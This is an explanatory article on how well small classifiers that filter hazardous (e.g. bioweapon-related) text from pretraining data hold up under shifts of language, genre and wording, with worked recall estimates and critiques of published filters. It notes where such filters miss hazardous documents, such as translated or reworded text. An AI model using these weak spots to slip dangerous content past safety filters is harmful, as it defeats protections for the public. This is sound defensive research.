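# Robustness of distilled hazard classifiers to new domains, languages and rewording

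## What the classifiers do and how a change of text affects them

A distilled hazard classifier is a small text model that scores how likely a document is to contain hazardous knowledge, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. Developers of large language models run it over the text they have gathered for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and delete the documents that score too high. The classifier is called "distilled" because a much larger language model (the teacher), or sometimes a group of experts, labels a sample of documents, and the small model (the student) learns to reproduce those labels with little compute.

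The sample rarely resembles the corpus. It may consist mostly of English web pages, scientific papers or text written by another model, while the corpus also holds patents, forum threads and pages in dozens of languages. This difference, called distribution shift, can make a classifier that did well in testing do badly in use. Few people have measured this effect on hazard filters directly, so most of the evidence comes from classifiers for related tasks, such as spotting medical text, toxicity or educational quality. These results show how a hazard filter could fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will.

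### Why developers filter, and why with a small model

Most safeguards against misuse come after pretraining. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or they screen its inputs and outputs. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can remove these protections, often with a little fine-tuning (further training on chosen text). Filtering instead removes hazardous text from the data before pretraining. EleutherAI's 2025 blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

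In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call data filtering an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities. They think it works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. They list its limits as high cost, filtering errors and harm to the quality of the dataset. They add that filtering is harder because the internet contains many languages and because whether a text counts as harmful depends on context.

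GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists pretraining filtering among five current safeguard practices. Developers filter for different things. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection removed sexual content and personal data from the corpus for its open-weight model of 501 billion parameters, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

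Fine-tuning can also undo the effects of filtering. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) ranks stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, and takes earlier work by Anthropic and by EleutherAI to suggest that it can weaken a model in one domain while largely sparing others. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing families. This took about 80 USD of computing time, even for the largest models. Protein models work on amino-acid sequences, so that price does not apply to models of ordinary text.

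Filtering a corpus by running the teacher on every document would cost too much. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in a related task in *LittleLearner*, where they wanted a corpus containing nothing above American elementary-school level. Labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus they started from, would have cost about USD 46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices.

A rough calculation gives the same picture in computing operations. Running a language model over text takes about two operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A 70-billion-parameter teacher run over 500 billion tokens therefore needs

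2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) = 7 × 10²² operations.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on a web corpus of that size, about 410 million documents. The whole training run took 3.14 × 10²² operations. Scanning the corpus with the teacher would have taken more than twice as many. The filter they actually used, a keyword list backed by a small classifier, added 0.83% to the training compute.

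That comparison somewhat overstates the small student's advantage, because their model had only 6.9 billion parameters. For a model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, the teacher's scan would cost roughly 2% as much as training. A very large developer could afford that, but it would have to pay again each time it changed its definition of a hazard or added new text.

Mid-sized models narrow the gap but don't close it. *propella-1* (2026) describes a model that annotates documents for general data curation. The 4-billion-parameter version labelled about 500 million documents in about three and a half hours on 3,936 GPUs, or nearly 14,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, ten billion documents would take about 275,000 GPU-hours.

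### From sample to filtered corpus

Building a filter starts with drawing a sample of documents to label. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web corpus annotated by subject and type of document, used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to label 104.6 million randomly sampled pages. Random sampling suits common categories, but hazards are rare. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about a hundred hazardous examples. Builders of hazard filters therefore sample from sources where the hazard is concentrated, such as an expert-curated set of virology papers. This makes the sample less representative of the corpus and is the source of much of the distribution shift in this field.

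The teacher then labels the examples using a written prompt that defines the category, so the prompt determines what counts as hazardous or harmless. Li and colleagues based their prompt on published curriculum standards and then refined it by automatic search. The student will tend to learn the teacher's systematic errors as correct.

Training the student costs less than the other steps, and past some point more labels of the same kind stop helping. Essential-Web trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on 12, 22, 42 and 82 billion tokens of labelled text and found no change in its agreement with other annotators. It did not test whether a different mix of documents would help, which is a more important question for a hazard filter.

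Shrinking the student further reduces accuracy, more for some properties than for others. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), a related study of general web filtering, used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to label 14 million documents and trained a 73-million-parameter network that works from a numerical summary of each document's first 512 tokens. Overall exact-match accuracy fell by 7.5%. The loss was about 2% for properties that show in the opening paragraphs, such as timeliness, but 17.4% for document type, which depends on the whole text. A hazard filter built this way would miss a dangerous protocol that appears late in a paper with a harmless introduction.

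The student gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer has to choose a threshold for removing documents. Developers usually do this by scoring labelled documents held back from training and checking which hazardous documents each candidate threshold would catch and which harmless ones it would wrongly remove. The student then scores the corpus, and the developer removes every document above the threshold.

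The scan often runs in stages, starting with the tests that need the least compute. Li and colleagues began with a vocabulary rule, followed it with a very light classifier, and used a third model, which needs 50 times more compute, only on the roughly 266 million documents where the earlier results agreed. How the stages combine affects the errors. In that pipeline any stage can delete a document, so unwanted text stays in the corpus only if every stage misses it. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reviews only the documents that the keyword list has caught, so a hazardous document without the listed words stays in the corpus however good the classifier is.

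### Counting the errors

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged and removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,135 | 97,865 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags: 865 / 1,000, or 0.865. The 135 it leaves in the corpus are misses, also called false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous: 865 / 2,000, or about 0.43. The 1,135 harmless documents it removes are false positives. F1 combines the two measures into a single number, their harmonic mean:

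F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.58.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. It is 98.7% in the table, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99%.

Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually reduces precision. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is seldom what a developer wants, since keeping a weapons protocol is worse than deleting a cookery page. On a benchmark of graded school texts, Li and colleagues' pipeline kept none of the material above elementary level, which is perfect recall if that material counts as the hazard, but it also removed about 65% of the elementary texts they wanted. They accepted this loss because they needed a sharp boundary more than they needed to keep all the elementary texts, but a developer of a general-purpose model could hardly accept a similar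 loss.

Evidence on how much missed documents matter is mixed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 64-million-parameter model on short stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed. The benefit of filtering shrank quickly when the filter missed even a few. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more optimistic. They removed medical knowledge by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer spends enough on pretraining. Both experiments use harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and neither establishes how many documents a real hazard filter can miss and still be effective. It is therefore prudent for a developer to assume that misses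 matter and to know where they occur.

### Three ways the text can change

Recall and precision depend on both the classifier and the text it is tested on. They can change on other text for three reasons, which require different fixes.

The genre, language or wording of the inputs may change while the content stays just as dangerous. A student trained on English web pages has learned which English words and page layouts go with the teacher's "hazardous" label. A Polish translation of a dangerous page contains few of those cues, so its score drops below the threshold, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.3, and the student misses it. Misses are the typical result, but false positives also occur. If every hazardous example in training was a scientific paper, the student may associate the style of a paper with hazard and flag harmless papers.

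Hazards may also become more or less common. Suppose the classifier in the table still catches 86.5% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags about 1.1% of harmless ones. In a part of the corpus where one document in a thousand is hazardous, precision falls from 43% to about 7%, so nearly everything the filter deletes is harmless. Where one document in ten is hazardous, precision rises to about 89%. Recall stays at 0.865 throughout, but the number of missed documents grows as hazards become more common, even though the classifier itself has not become any better or worse.

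The definition of hazardous material may also change, as when a developer tightens its policy or a test set was labeled by people who used a different definition. If the new definition is broader, some documents that the classifier rightly kept become misses, and if it is narrower, some correct removals become false positives. Testing against the old labels will not reveal these errors.

Li and colleagues ran into this when they checked their pipeline on WeeBit, a collection of texts that other people had sorted by school grade. The pipeline kept 2.48% of 6,000 passages labelled as above elementary level, about 149 apparent misses. The researchers read these by hand and found that only three contained concepts that were too advanced. The others were leftover text from web scraping or had no educational content. Nearly all the apparent misses came from a difference between the pipeline's definition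 of elementary level and WeeBit's. The same could easily happen to a hazard filter, in either direction, because experts' and teacher models' labels may differ on which virology papers are dangerous.

Moving a classifier to new text tends to involve several of these changes at once. Forum posts in another language, for example, look different and probably also contain hazards at a different rate. A builder can distinguish the causes by having experts label a fresh sample of the new text under the current policy. If recall against those labels has dropped, the change in inputs is the likely cause. If recall and the rate of false positives among harmless documents are unchanged but precision has moved, hazards have become rarer or more common. If the experts disagree with the teacher's labels on the same documents, retraining on more of the teacher's labels will not help.

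### Overall recall as a weighted average

A corpus is a collection of slices, meaning parts that share a source, genre or language, and recall can differ widely between them. Write H for the number of hazardous documents in the corpus, Hₛ for the number in slice s, and Rₛ for the classifier's recall on that slice. The classifier catches Rₛ × Hₛ hazardous documents in each slice. Adding these up and dividing by H gives

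overall recall = Σₛ (Hₛ / H) × Rₛ.

Each slice's weight is its share of the hazardous documents, not its share of the whole corpus. If scientific papers make up 2% of the text but 20% of the hazardous documents, their weight is 0.2.

The following invented example splits up the 1,000 hazardous documents from the earlier table.

| Slice | Hazardous documents | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
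| English web pages | 700 | 0.95 | 665 | 35 |
| Scientific papers | 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 40 |
| Non-English text | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.865 | 865 | 135 |

Overall recall is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.865. A developer who tested only on English web pages would report 0.95. The overall figure is more representative, but it still hides the main weakness. In a set of 1,000 hazardous documents, the filter would miss 135, and 60 of those would come from the 100 that are not in English. Developers deciding where to spend effort would therefore gain more by raising non-English recall from 0.40 to 0.80, which would catch 40 more documents, than by making the filter perfect on English web pages, which would catch 35 more.

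The weights are hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance how many hazardous documents each slice holds. Counting only the hazardous documents the classifier flags gives a biased answer, because it undercounts the slices where the classifier is weak. In the example, non-English text makes up 10% of the hazards but under 5% of the hazards caught. If its share of the hazards were 30% and that of English web pages fell to 50%, the same classifier at the same threshold would have an overall recall of 0.755. To estimate the weights, a developer has to label some of the documents that the classifier would have kept.

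## Testing a classifier separately on each kind of text

A classifier's average score across several kinds of text can hide poor performance on one of them. A test set of documents unlike anything in the corpus is worse, because it leaves every kind untested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may have had this problem in 2025 with a filter for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its experiment is one of the few published trials of a filter aimed at real hazards.

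### Anthropic's CBRN filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of spotting CBRN content. Two prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to flag documents that broke written rules, with a different focus in each version. A third fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled harmful and harmless text. A fourth compared two language models, one specialised in CBRN material, and flagged documents whose words the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one did. The fifth was fastText, a very light classifier that works from short word sequences. The sixth used a list of dangerous names and scored each document by how densely they occurred in it.

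The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam benchmark. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which does not refuse requests, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons.

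On this test set, the prompted Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model instead. They also tried combining the small model with the list of names, and following it with the prompted Sonnet as a second step. They then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each, and compared the models' answers to WMDP questions.

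The model trained on data filtered by the second step did slightly better on the harmful questions than the model trained with no filter, even though the test scores suggested that the second step would help. Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic test documents (distribution shift), or harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. They tested neither explanation, and both could be true. Answers to weapons questions are probably easy to tell apart from answers to exam questions, so a prompt that defines harm poorly could score 0.96 on them and still misjudge borderline papers and manuals in a real corpus.

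The list of names brought no consistent gain either, so the team kept the small fine-tuned classifier alone. At the threshold they chose, the model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The harmless evaluations showed no significant loss at that threshold. The filter therefore did some good, but this result doesn't show how many hazardous documents it missed, or in which slices. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the material they wanted to remove, which is evidence of precision. They don't report reading samples of the documents the filter kept, where the misses would be.

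### Listing the slices

A better test starts by listing every source and language in the corpus, with its share of the tokens and the number of labelled documents from it. If patents make up 4% of the corpus and Polish pages 2%, but the labelled set contains no patents and only eleven Polish pages, the overall score doesn't show how well the classifier performs on either. Testing every combination of source and language is impractical, so it makes sense to start with the largest ones and those most likely to contain hazards, such as scientific papers.

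Before labelling anything, the builder can check how much of each slice the classifier removes. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) did this for a related task, testing ten filters that developers use to select good-quality or English text. It sorted 10.3 million websites by topic, by the author's occupation and by region, using the sites' own "about" pages. One set of quality rules removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from women's fashion sites. A language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to Eastern Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe, although an earlier check had classed all of them as English. A builder can use differences like these to choose which slices to examine, but can't calculate recall from them, because a slice with few removals may hold few hazards or many missed ones.

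Recall can vary widely between sources that look alike. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, estimated what share of personal attacks moderation had removed from six Reddit forums. The figure was about 10% on the politics forum and 84% on the legal advice forum. Both are upper bounds, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. Reddit's moderation involves people as well as software, so these figures are weak evidence about classifiers, but they show that a single recall figure for "forum posts" could be badly wrong for any one forum.

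Each slice therefore needs its own test set, recall and precision. Summary scores can't replace these measures. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that even F1 can hide low recall when precision is high. Rewording can occur in any slice, since anyone can reword any document, and it has its own measure, the flip rate, which a later section explains.

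### Finding enough hazardous documents

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the builder can label a random sample of the documents the classifier flagged in the slice. Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on how many hazardous documents the classifier kept, and these are rare among the kept documents.

If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one on average, and more than a third of samples contain none. Finding 100 hazardous documents would mean labeling about a million. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% takes labels for about 96,000 randomly chosen documents. By the same formula, estimating a rate of one in 10,000 with the same relative precision takes about 960,000.

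One way to avoid this problem is to start from documents already known to be positive. *Essential-Web v1.0* measured recall on topics such as mathematics by choosing websites that people had judged to be at least 90% on topic and counting every page on them as a positive. It reported both the share of these pages that a classifier found and the share of the whole corpus that the classifier returned. On recall alone, a classifier that returned everything would look perfect. The equivalent for a hazard filter would be a set of dangerous documents picked by experts for each slice. Experts would pick these documents from places where they thought to look, so recall on them is probably higher than on hazards elsewhere in the slice.

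The other way is to sample by score. The builder runs the classifier over the slice, divides the documents into bands by score, and labels a random sample from every band, including the lowest. Each band's result then has to be scaled up to the size of the band:

estimated hazardous documents in a band = documents in the band × (hazardous documents found / documents labelled).

Here is an invented slice of one million documents, with a removal threshold of 0.5.

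| Score | Documents | Labelled | Hazardous among those labelled | Estimated hazardous in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (removed) | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4,000 | 400 | 3 | 30 |
| Below 0.1 | 995,600 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 33 | 90 |

Estimated recall is 60 / 90, or about 0.67. Without the scaling, it would be 30 / 33, or 0.91, which is far too high because the sample included half of the top band but only a tenth of the middle one. Labeling 1,600 documents this way finds 33 hazardous ones. If the estimate of 90 hazardous documents is right, a random sample of the same size would usually contain none.

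The bottom row is the weakest part of this estimate. When a random sample of n documents contains no hazards, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3 / n. For 1,000 labels that is 0.3%, or about 3,000 hazardous documents in the lowest band. If one of the 1,000 had been hazardous, it would have represented about 996 documents, and estimated recall would have dropped from 0.67 to about 0.06.

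*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same problem in searches for legal evidence. In its example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it doesn't return, so its recall is 0.25. Labelling 100 returned documents and 100 unreturned ones gives an average recall estimate of 0.31. About one time in twenty, the sample of unreturned documents contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is 1. Webber adds that people who evaluate their own systems have an incentive to keep this sample small, because a small sample is less likely to include a relevant document that the search missed.

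Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, tested image classifiers on categories that make up 0.1% of the data or less by labelling only images near the top of the ranking. They accepted that this might undercount misses because it made their estimates much steadier. Leaving out low scores is reasonable when the classifier ranks nearly all true positives high, but it may not do so under distribution shift. For example, a hazardous Polish page can score 0.02, and a test that leaves out low scores would not count it as a miss.

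In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) audited a classifier for another related task, detecting harmful web text. They ran it over a large pretraining corpus and had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents with the top severity score, the model confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. Many of the false alarms were spam, source code and safety data sheets. The audit left out every document that scored below the flagging threshold, about 95% of the corpus, so, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, it could not measure how many severe documents the classifier missed. By their figures, the severe documents it caught make up roughly 0.04% of the corpus. If just one in 1,000 of the unexamined documents were severe, recall would be below 30%.

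A builder can make the lowest band more informative by dividing it again using something other than the student's score, such as keyword matches or the teacher's output. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) give a general method for this in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They split the data into groups, choose documents within each group with a probability that depends on a score, and give less weight to documents that were more likely to be chosen. The estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every document the classifier might have got wrong has some chance of being chosen.

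The experiments used images and tables of data to estimate error rates, not recall. On one set of medical records, sampling by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. This gain can disappear if the scores are badly misleading or the groups are uninformative. On one set of handwritten digits, sampling by score alone did better than the combined method.

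Results on text are similar. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that picks out paragraphs about wages from a central bank's notes on its talks with firms. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014. On the Reddit forums, Wei and colleagues needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than with random sampling, although they had trained their scoring model on a different forum. They recommend dividing the scores into bands with equal numbers of documents, labelling a small pilot sample from each, and then labelling more documents in the bands where the pilot results are most mixed. However, their target made up several percent of the comments. If a hazard appeared in only one document in 10,000, even the top band of eight would be almost entirely harmless,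 so a hazard filter needs much narrower bands at the top.

### How certain the figure for a slice is

A recall of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing how many hazardous documents were tested. If a classifier catches 95 of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for its true recall runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. If it catches 19 of 20, the interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99, so the classifier could be missing nearly a quarter of the hazardous documents of that kind.

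The Wilson interval is a standard range for a proportion. For k documents caught out of n it is

[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For recall, n counts only the hazardous documents. A test set of 5,000 documents with 20 hazardous ones among them has an n of 20.

The more familiar formula, the proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For 19 of 20 it gives an upper limit above 1, and for 20 of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the classifier never misses. The Wilson interval for 20 of 20 starts at 0.84. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals from the familiar formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. It also argues that a large benchmark with different sub-tasks needs a separate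 interval for each sub-task, and the same applies to the slices of a corpus.

Anglin calculates the required sample sizes using a close relative of the Wilson interval. If true recall is 0.90, estimating it to within 0.05 takes 145 hazardous documents, and estimating it to within 0.10 takes 40. If true recall is 0.80, estimating it to within 0.05 takes 245. Ten slices could therefore require well over a thousand hazardous documents. A builder who can't find that many will have to test fewer slices or accept wide intervals, and should then judge the filter by the lower end of each interval.

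These figures assume that the documents are independent, and documents from one website or author often aren't. The usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + ρ × (B − 1),

where B is the average number of documents per source and ρ measures how similar the classifier's results are within a source. With 300 hazardous posts from ten forums and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, so the 300 posts carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. With so few forums, Anglin recommends a further correction that widens the interval again. If the filter will run on unfamiliar sources, all documents from a given source should also go either into training or into the test. Otherwise the classifier can score well by learning the habits of particular authors.

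The simple Wilson formula suits a random sample of hazardous documents, but not an estimate built from score bands, where one sampled document may represent two documents and another a thousand. For separate samples of flagged and unflagged documents, Webber recommends simulating many plausible counts of relevant documents in each part, computing recall for each pair of counts, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

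### What a teacher's labels can certify

If the teacher labels the test sets to save the expense of expert labels, the results measure how well the student copies the teacher. Suppose a slice of Polish pages contains 100 hazardous documents, and the teacher recognises 60 of them. The student flags 54 of those 60 and 2 of the 40 that the teacher missed. Its recall is 54 / 60, or 0.90, against the teacher's labels, but only 56 / 100, or 0.56, against the true labels.

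Low agreement with the teacher is a warning that the student has probably failed to carry over what it learned. High agreement is reassuring only where experts have checked the teacher. *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazards, acknowledges a similar problem. One classifier selected the training data and also defined some of the test sets, so both may share that classifier's blind spots. The test figures of O'Brien and colleagues are also partly circular, as the next section explains.

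Experts can check the teacher on a sample and correct for its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for language models that grade other models' answers, using two rates measured on human-labelled examples. Applied to hazards, these are sensitivity, which is the teacher's recall, and specificity, the share of harmless documents that it labels harmless. If the teacher labels a share p of a slice as hazardous, the true share is

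(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a teacher with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.999 flags 0.7% of a slice, the true share of hazards is about 1%. This correction could help a builder estimate how many hazards each slice holds, but experts have to measure both rates on that slice, since a teacher may recognise 95% of hazards in English and 60% in Polish. The correction also works poorly for very rare hazards. If one text in 10,000 is hazardous, a teacher with these rates would raise about 17 false alarms for every hazard it found, and a tiny error in the specificity would badly distort the estimate.

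Correcting the student's recall is harder still. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust a model judge's measured error rates for mistakes in the human labels, assuming that the humans' and the model's mistakes are unrelated. That assumption fails for a student trained on a teacher's labels. In the Polish example, the student caught 2 of the 40 documents that the teacher missed, but would have caught about 36 if their mistakes were unrelated. The builder therefore needs experts to label documents in each important slice, including some that both teacher and student classified as harmless. Experts make mistakes too, so a second expert should label part of the sample without seeing the first one's answers.

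## Moving between scientific papers and web pages

Expert labels for biological hazards tend to come from scientific papers, while most pretraining text comes from the web. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that backs up a keyword list with a small classifier. They had expert labels for tens of thousands of papers but none for web pages, although they pretrained their model mainly on English web text. They expected this mismatch to cause problems and took three steps to counter it. Their experiment doesn't show which of these steps helped, and their recall figure covers much less of the web than it seems to.

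### The training data of the Deep Ignorance filter

The expert labels came from WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related questions. WMDP had released 24,453 papers on the topics behind its biology questions and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The first set contains proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close enough to a hazardous subject to stand in for it in public experiments. Labels like these, from experts or expert-curated collections, are called gold labels.

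WMDP kept its general papers clear of the benchmark's topics partly by excluding papers with certain keywords. This probably left few borderline papers in the harmless set, so a classifier could learn to separate the two sets without learning to judge borderline ones.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-large, a text model with 395 million parameters.

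| Source | To remove | To keep | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-labelled documents, mostly papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The first countermeasure was to rewrite papers in other formats. A Llama model turned each proxy paper into a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers. All versions of a paper went into the same split (training, validation or test), so the classifier could not score well just by recognising a paper it had trained on.

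The prompts limited how far the rewrites could move from the originals. For lectures and articles, they required graduate-level writing that kept all technical terminology, numbers and statistical findings, so the results have the format of a lecture but the vocabulary of a paper. Training on these rewrites may teach a student model to ignore layout and tone, but it can't teach the model to recognise a dangerous method explained in everyday words.

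Rewriting may also have taught the student to treat the rewriting model's style as a sign of hazard. The researchers rewrote every proxy paper but only some of the harmless ones, so 71% of the rewrites carry the "remove" label, against 21% of the gold-labelled documents. Relying on style could therefore reduce the student's training error, but the student would then flag too many harmless texts written in that style, and the style would not help it detect hazardous pages written by people. Nobody has checked whether this happened. Rewriting the same proportion of harmless and hazardous documents would avoid the risk.

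As a second countermeasure, O'Brien and colleagues added documents from economics, physics, chemistry, law and offensive cybersecurity as harmless examples. A student trained only on biology might respond unpredictably to a physics paper. The cybersecurity documents count as harmless only because this filter was not designed to detect them, so a developer who wants one filter for several hazards would have to relabel them.

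The third countermeasure is the only one that added real web pages. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 pages that the keyword list had already flagged. Most of the pages used in training were harmless, so they mainly taught the student to recognise harmless pages that contain virology terms. The student had far fewer examples of hazardous web pages. More than 90% of the 67,517 documents it learned to remove were papers or rewritten papers.

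It is also unclear how accurate Llama's labels were. O'Brien and colleagues chose a prompt that did well on their validation documents, where the expert labels came from papers and the other WMDP collections. Good results on those documents don't guarantee accurate labels for news stories and health advice. The prompt also instructed Llama to count borderline documents as hazardous, and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID.

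The resulting errors included removing a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. The very low removal threshold probably contributed.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test any of the three countermeasures alone. They trained the final classifier with all three and published no precision or recall for it, so readers can't tell whether the rewrites helped, made no difference or did harm.

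Testing them separately would have needed little extra computing. By the researchers' accounting, generating the synthetic text took about half of the filtering pipeline's 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, while training the classifier took 6.08 × 10¹⁸, or about 2%. Three countermeasures that can each be on or off give eight combinations, and training a classifier for every one would have taken

8 × (6.08 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations,

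less than a fifth of what the pipeline used. The harder part would have been getting experts to label enough web pages to compare the eight classifiers on.

### What the keyword list's recall figure covers

The only published precision and recall figures for this filter are for the keyword list. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text from the 15,231 proxy papers in the training set. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document is flagged if it contains at least two of them.

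They tested the list twice, first on papers and rewrites, then with web pages added.

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web pages | 98.21% | 44.02% |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably catching the vast majority of proxy documents, but they used the list itself to choose the web pages in their test set. If the list had flagged every one of those pages, its recall on them would be 100% however many hazardous pages it missed elsewhere. The slight rise in recall when they added web pages therefore doesn't show that the list works at least as well on the web as on papers.

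The published counts fit this explanation. The first test set has 2,444 proxy papers and 7,338 rewrites of them, or 9,782 documents to catch. A recall of 98.02% means the list caught

0.9802 × 9,782 ≈ 9,588.

A precision of 58.28% means it flagged 9,588 / 0.5828 ≈ 16,452 documents in all, so about 6,864 of them were false positives.

The web pages add 1,027 documents to catch and 6,637 harmless ones. If the list flagged every one of them, then

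recall = (9,588 + 1,027) / (9,782 + 1,027) = 10,615 / 10,809 ≈ 98.21%

precision = 10,615 / (10,615 + 6,864 + 6,637) = 10,615 / 24,116 ≈ 44.02%.

Both results match the published figures to two decimal places. The second test contained no hazardous web pages that lacked the listed terms, so it gives no information about such pages.

The 98.02% from the first test was measured under favourable conditions. The test papers came from the same expert-curated collection as the papers that supplied the terms, and the prompts for two of the three kinds of rewrite required the technical terms to be kept. The list would probably do nearly as well on other virology papers, but the test doesn't measure how well it would do on a web page that describes the same work in plain language.

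The web pages do give a useful estimate of precision. Llama labelled 1,027 of the 7,664 flagged pages in the test set as hazardous, or 13.4%. The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, about 34.5 million. If the labelled pages are typical of these, about 4.6 million of the flagged documents contain proxy knowledge.

Overall recall then depends on the 375 million documents that the list did not flag. If one in 1,000 of them contains proxy knowledge, the list misses about 375,000 documents and its recall is

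4.6 / (4.6 + 0.375) ≈ 0.92.

If the rate is one in 100, recall falls to about 0.55. Experts could distinguish these cases by labelling a fairly small sample. If they found no proxy knowledge in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged pages, the true rate would very likely be below one in 1,000.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been difficult. Instead, they judged the filter by testing the language models they trained. On WMDP's biology questions, after removing those that a model could answer from the options alone, filtering with the keyword list lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the options side by side, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%. Guessing gives 25% in both formats, so the filter removed all of the model's advantage over chance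 in the second but only about 42% of it in the first. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain part of the difference.

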